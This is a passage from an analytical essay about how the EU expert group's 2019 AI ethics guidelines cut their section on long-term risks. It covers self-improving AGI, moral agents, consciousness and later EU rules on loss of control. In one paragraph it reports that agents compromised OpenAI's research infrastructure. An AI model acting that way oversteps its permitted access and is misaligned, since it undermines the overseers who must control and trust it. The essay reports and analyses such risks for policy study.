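| AI is specific to one domain | No longer true | One model can write code, analyse experiments and advise on a tenancy dispute |
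| Trained experts must specify AI's targets precisely | Mostly untrue | Anyone can give an agent a task in plain language, though people still choose the goals |
| General AI develops a more powerful successor | Partly met | Agents do a large share of the work alongside human researchers |
| It does so unsupervised | Unmet | People set priorities and decide what to train and release |
| A system reaches its own normative judgments | Partly met | Models judge new moral cases, but by norms that companies trained into them |
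| It acts on those judgments autonomously | Partly met | Agents can refuse or change a task, within limits that people set |
| A system has subjective experience | Unknown | There is no accepted theory or test |

#### Self-improvement

Of the three concerns, self-improvement has the best evidence, because AI companies have begun to measure it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

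Success rates are more informative than workdays of agent effort, because an agent can be busy all day without achieving anything. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code to run and serve models.

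Faster work need not mean faster progress, so it helps to look at the resulting models. The evaluation organisation METR sent staff to Anthropic, another leading developer, for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which is different from AI doing 80% of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it.

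The estimate has weaknesses. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

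Observers disagree about what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a sudden takeoff. The disagreement is largely about bottlenecks. If agents did 80% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only five times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become such a bottleneck, and computing power may be another. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

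These developments differ from the group's definition mainly because they are not "unsupervised". At OpenAI, people still choose the research priorities, and they intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report. But the group's worry about goals is already relevant. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. The company says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

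Floridi asked for something in computer science that makes the danger even remotely plausible. These measurements are evidence of that kind for self-improving AGI. They don't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and growth may still level off, but they give the concern some support, which the teapot lacks.

#### Moral agents and consciousness

Whether moral agents exist yet depends on how one reads "autonomously". A chatbot can give a reasoned verdict on a dilemma nobody has put to it before, and an agent can decline a task it classes as harmful. Such systems meet both of the group's conditions in a loose sense, but not in a strict one, because a company trained the model to judge in this way. But the strict sense would also exclude people, who get most of their morals from their parents and teachers. A more useful test is whether the system can depart from the norms its makers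 intended and act on the result. The hospital program that rewrites the priority rule would pass this test, but a chatbot that refuses to help with a burglary, as its makers wanted, would not.

The evidence is hardest to interpret for consciousness. A language model's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe theirs and could produce the same sentences whether or not it felt anything. Metzinger's conditions don't help much either. The first is consciousness itself, which is the point in question, and a model's ability to describe itself and its limits doesn't show that it has a conscious model of itself.

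The group's definition is ambiguous because it covers systems that "may" have subjective experience. If this means systems whose consciousness nobody can rule out, some people would say that today's models already qualify. If it means systems that really are conscious, nobody can tell whether today's models qualify. The same uncertainty affects Metzinger's ban. A company that trains a larger chatbot isn't trying to create consciousness, but whether it "knowingly risks" doing so depends on whether size and complexity matter, which a theory of consciousness would have to explain.

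## How the long-term passage was cut, and who wanted what

In April 2019 the expert group kept a paragraph headed "Potential longer-term concerns", but shortened it and replaced its four footnotes with two. The paragraph still opens with the statement that AI is domain-specific and needs experts to specify its targets, but the rest differs from the earlier version.

| Point | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
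|---|---|---|
| Status of the concerns | Can be "identified", though speculative | Can be "hypothesized" |
| Probability | May be very low | No statement |
| Examples | Three, in the main text | Five, in a footnote |
| Explanation of the examples | A footnote on each | None |
| Request | Invest resources in reducing uncertainty | Assess the topics regularly |
| Black swans | Probability not computable | Probability can be estimated, with high uncertainty |
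| Disagreement | Notice above the paragraph | Remark that many consider the examples unrealistic |

The change from "identified" to "hypothesized" matters least, because the expert group's draft already described the concerns as "by their very nature speculative". The group dropped that qualification when it adopted the more cautious verb.

The April version treats probability better. The group stopped suggesting that the probability might be very low and accepted that people can estimate it, which removed the tension in the draft. A forecaster might put the chance of some event between 0.1% and 10%, and a range that wide is worth revisiting in a year, when there may be better evidence. The call for regular assessments therefore fits the new footnote, whereas the old one left no estimates to update.

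But an assessment is a smaller request than an investment. Investment would have paid for new research, for instance on theories of consciousness. A committee can assess a topic quickly by reading existing research. The group didn't say in either version who should do the work.

The examples were cut the most. The April footnote names AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) and transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did). This list is longer than the draft's, but it says only that some people worry about these things, without explaining why. The draft had explained that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers, and that a self-improving system might lose the values its designers gave it. The footnote doesn't mention self-improvement at all, although it is the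 concern for which there is now the best evidence.

The group also deleted the passage's only demand on developers, a line in the draft's footnote on self-improving AGI saying that research in this area should follow safety conditions and "the ethics of risk".

A single verdict on five different things replaced them. Somebody might expect AGI within twenty years and think conscious machines impossible, but the footnote divides people only into those who accept the list and those who find it unrealistic. It also gives no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the "many" sceptics were a majority. Transformative AI is the oddest item to call unrealistic, because the group had opened the draft's summary by describing AI as "one of the most transformative forces of our time". The technical term means something stronger than that, but the group did not define it.

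Klöver and Fanta overstated the cut when they reported that the section had "disappeared completely" and left only a hint in a footnote. The heading, a short paragraph and a request for action all remained. Their report is right about the examples, though, so a reader who skips footnotes would not know that the group had discussed conscious machines.

### The consultation

The group had asked the public for specific input on this passage, but the answers did not help it decide. Smuha calls AGI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example" of topics on which commenters contradicted each other. They disagreed about whether to include these concerns in the document and how to describe them, and the group's members were divided in the same way. On other subjects the comments converged, and the group could follow them.

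It published a summary of the feedback, with its responses, on the same day as the final text. Rugani (2023), in *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance*, discusses many of the changes that followed the consultation, but the long-term passage is not among his examples. He suggests that the consultation led the group to be more ambitious and take a broader approach, but the group became less ambitious on long-term risks.

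One of the changes he lists does bear on artificial consciousness. In April the group added a requirement on societal and environmental well-being, under which developers should consider the environment and "other sentient beings" as stakeholders. The group probably had animals in mind, but the wording would also cover a machine that could suffer. In the same revision, the group removed its explanation of why machine suffering might matter.

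The Conference of European Churches' *Comments on Draft Ethics Guidelines on AI* (2019) took the passage seriously for its own reasons. The churches argued that the longer-term consequences go beyond law and injustice and concern the natural disposition of the human being, especially where artificial consciousness and moral decision-making are involved. They called religions "an indispensable interlocutor" on such questions. The charge that the examples are unrealistic does little to weaken this argument, because one can ask what a conscious machine would mean for our idea of a person without expecting one to exist. But the argument is hard to turn into guidance for a software company.

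More surprisingly, the response from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research group, does not discuss the passage. In *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, Avin and Belfield concentrated on robustness, safety and malicious use. Their proposals included mathematical proofs that a system will work as intended, "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and protection for whistleblowers. They also criticised the "robot apocalypse" trope and asked for more level-headed accounts of AI's dangers.

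Although the institute has "existential risk" in its name, its submission gave the members who wanted to keep the paragraph nothing to cite. Perhaps its researchers thought they would have more influence with practical methods, several of which would also be useful against long-term risks. For example, Avin and Belfield suggested that it might sometimes be feasible to monitor the inputs to AI, including hardware, much as inspectors monitor fissile material. Such monitoring could reveal a very large training run, whether the danger came from a criminal or from the model itself.

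### The last meeting

The group aimed to agree in principle on the first two chapters by 14 February, according to the timetable in Metzinger's slides of 19 March. The first chapter had contained the critical concerns in December, and the long-term passage was still unsettled more than a month after the February target. Smuha writes that no point provoked as much discussion as AGI and artificial moral agents, which members debated until the last hour of the last meeting. Under the timetable, the group was due to deliver the guidelines to the Commission the next day.

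Klöver and Fanta report that two members, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. Dignum is an academic who works on the ethics of AI, and Floridi is a philosopher who later dismissed superintelligence as a distraction. The journalists do not say who told them about the threats, and they quote neither Dignum nor Floridi. They had interviewed Metzinger, who was on the other side. The report is believable in Floridi's case because he has written strongly against such speculation, but it is one side's account of a closed meeting.

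If the threats were real, they would have carried a lot of weight, because the group needed consensus, had little time, and would have been embarrassed to lose two well-known people in the field just before it published ethics guidelines. But the concerns stayed in a footnote to the document, and both members signed it. Either they settled for less than they had demanded, or they had objected to something narrower, such as presenting the examples in the main text as the view of the whole group.

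Smuha's account makes the second explanation more plausible. She writes that members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. The published passage follows this division closely, with the point members agreed on in the paragraph and the disputed ones in the footnote. She does not mention artificial consciousness among the most disputed points, although it ended up in the same footnote.

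#### Did industry remove it?

The two people reported to have threatened to leave were academics. Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board, as Klöver and Fanta point out, but he also has philosophical reasons for his view. The two journalists describe how the long-term passage was cut in an article about how industry weakened the guidelines, and Metzinger's op-ed on ethics washing also encourages readers to see the cut as industry's doing. Metzinger complains, in remarks Haggstrom quotes, that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

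The red lines were also cut before the long-term passage. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, reports that an earlier leaked draft had a "Red Lines" section listing uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory". This supports Metzinger's account of the red lines, which were gone by December. The long-term passage was still in the December draft, with its examples and explanations. Industry members could have returned to it in the spring, but if they wanted both gone, it is odd that they didn't have both removed at the same time.

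Companies also had less at stake in the long-term paragraph, which asked mainly for research, than in a red line against face recognition, which would have threatened products already on sale. Commercial interest did not clearly favour keeping or cutting the paragraph. Some firms may have disliked seeing AI associated with catastrophe in an official document, and others may have preferred a debate about distant dangers to one about their current products.

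Industry made up half the group, so the "many" who found the examples unrealistic probably included a good number of its representatives. Smuha's statement that opinions on AGI "often" did not reflect the stakeholder groups allows for this. Still, the labels are not a reliable guide to anyone's views. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, sat in the group as an investor, but he had also helped to found CSER and had long warned about advanced AI. His background puts him closer to Metzinger than to Floridi on this subject, whatever he argued in the meetings.

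The evidence best supports the view that a real disagreement among scholars weakened the passage, that the consensus rule favoured the sceptics, and that some industry members were content with the result. Metzinger's slides fit this view better than his op-ed does. In the slides, he complained that industry dominated the guidelines, but he listed AGI and artificial consciousness under a separate heading, "unsolved issues", together with the question of what "explicability" means. He also called the guidelines "short-sighted".

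He and Haggstrom drafted their unsuccessful passages towards the end of the group's work. Haggstrom does not say what they were about. Long-term risk is a natural guess, since he had written a book that deals with it, but the episode is weak evidence about the long-term passage.

### Regular assessments

The group had called for regular assessments without assigning them to anyone. Its own follow-up work was on the guidelines' assessment list, which it tested from June to December 2019 with over 350 stakeholders, by Rugani's count. The European Commission describes the final list, which the group presented in July 2020, as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. Such a checklist can help a hospital examine its diagnostic software, but it cannot replace a periodic review of whether AGI has become more likely. The group could not have carried out regular assessments itself,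 because its mandate also ended in July 2020, according to the Commission.

In his March slides, Metzinger asked for 12.5% of the investment to go to a European Ethics Hub and a network across all European universities, where academics could continue the debate. A standing institution with a budget would have had the staff and a reason to return to the question every year.

EU law now assigns much of this work to the companies that build the most advanced models. The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that the most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce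 the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

In recital 110, which explains the rules, legislators mention problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models copying themselves or "training other models". Training other models comes close to the group's deleted definition of a system that develops its own successor. EU law treated one of AGI's main dangers as something for companies to check, six years after many of the experts had called AGI unrealistic.

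The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Independent experts wrote it to help companies meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories should consider model capabilities such as self-improvement and automating AI research. The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in other ways that they comply with the law.

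These rules are stronger than what the group requested in either version, since they bind particular companies and require them to act on what they find. But they have a gap for self-improvement, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If a company used an unreleased model only to design the next one, the unreleased model could fall outside the Act even though it was doing what worried the group. The rules would then not apply until the company decided to sell a later generation.

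Neither document mentions artificial consciousness. The AI Act uses the word "consciousness" only for people, when it bans certain manipulative techniques that work beyond a person's awareness. The code comes slightly closer by listing "non-human welfare" among its examples of other risks that signatories should consider. Like "sentient beings" in the 2019 guidelines, the phrase was most likely meant to refer to animals. A developer who suspected that a model could suffer might assess that risk under this heading, but would find no guidance there on how to do so.
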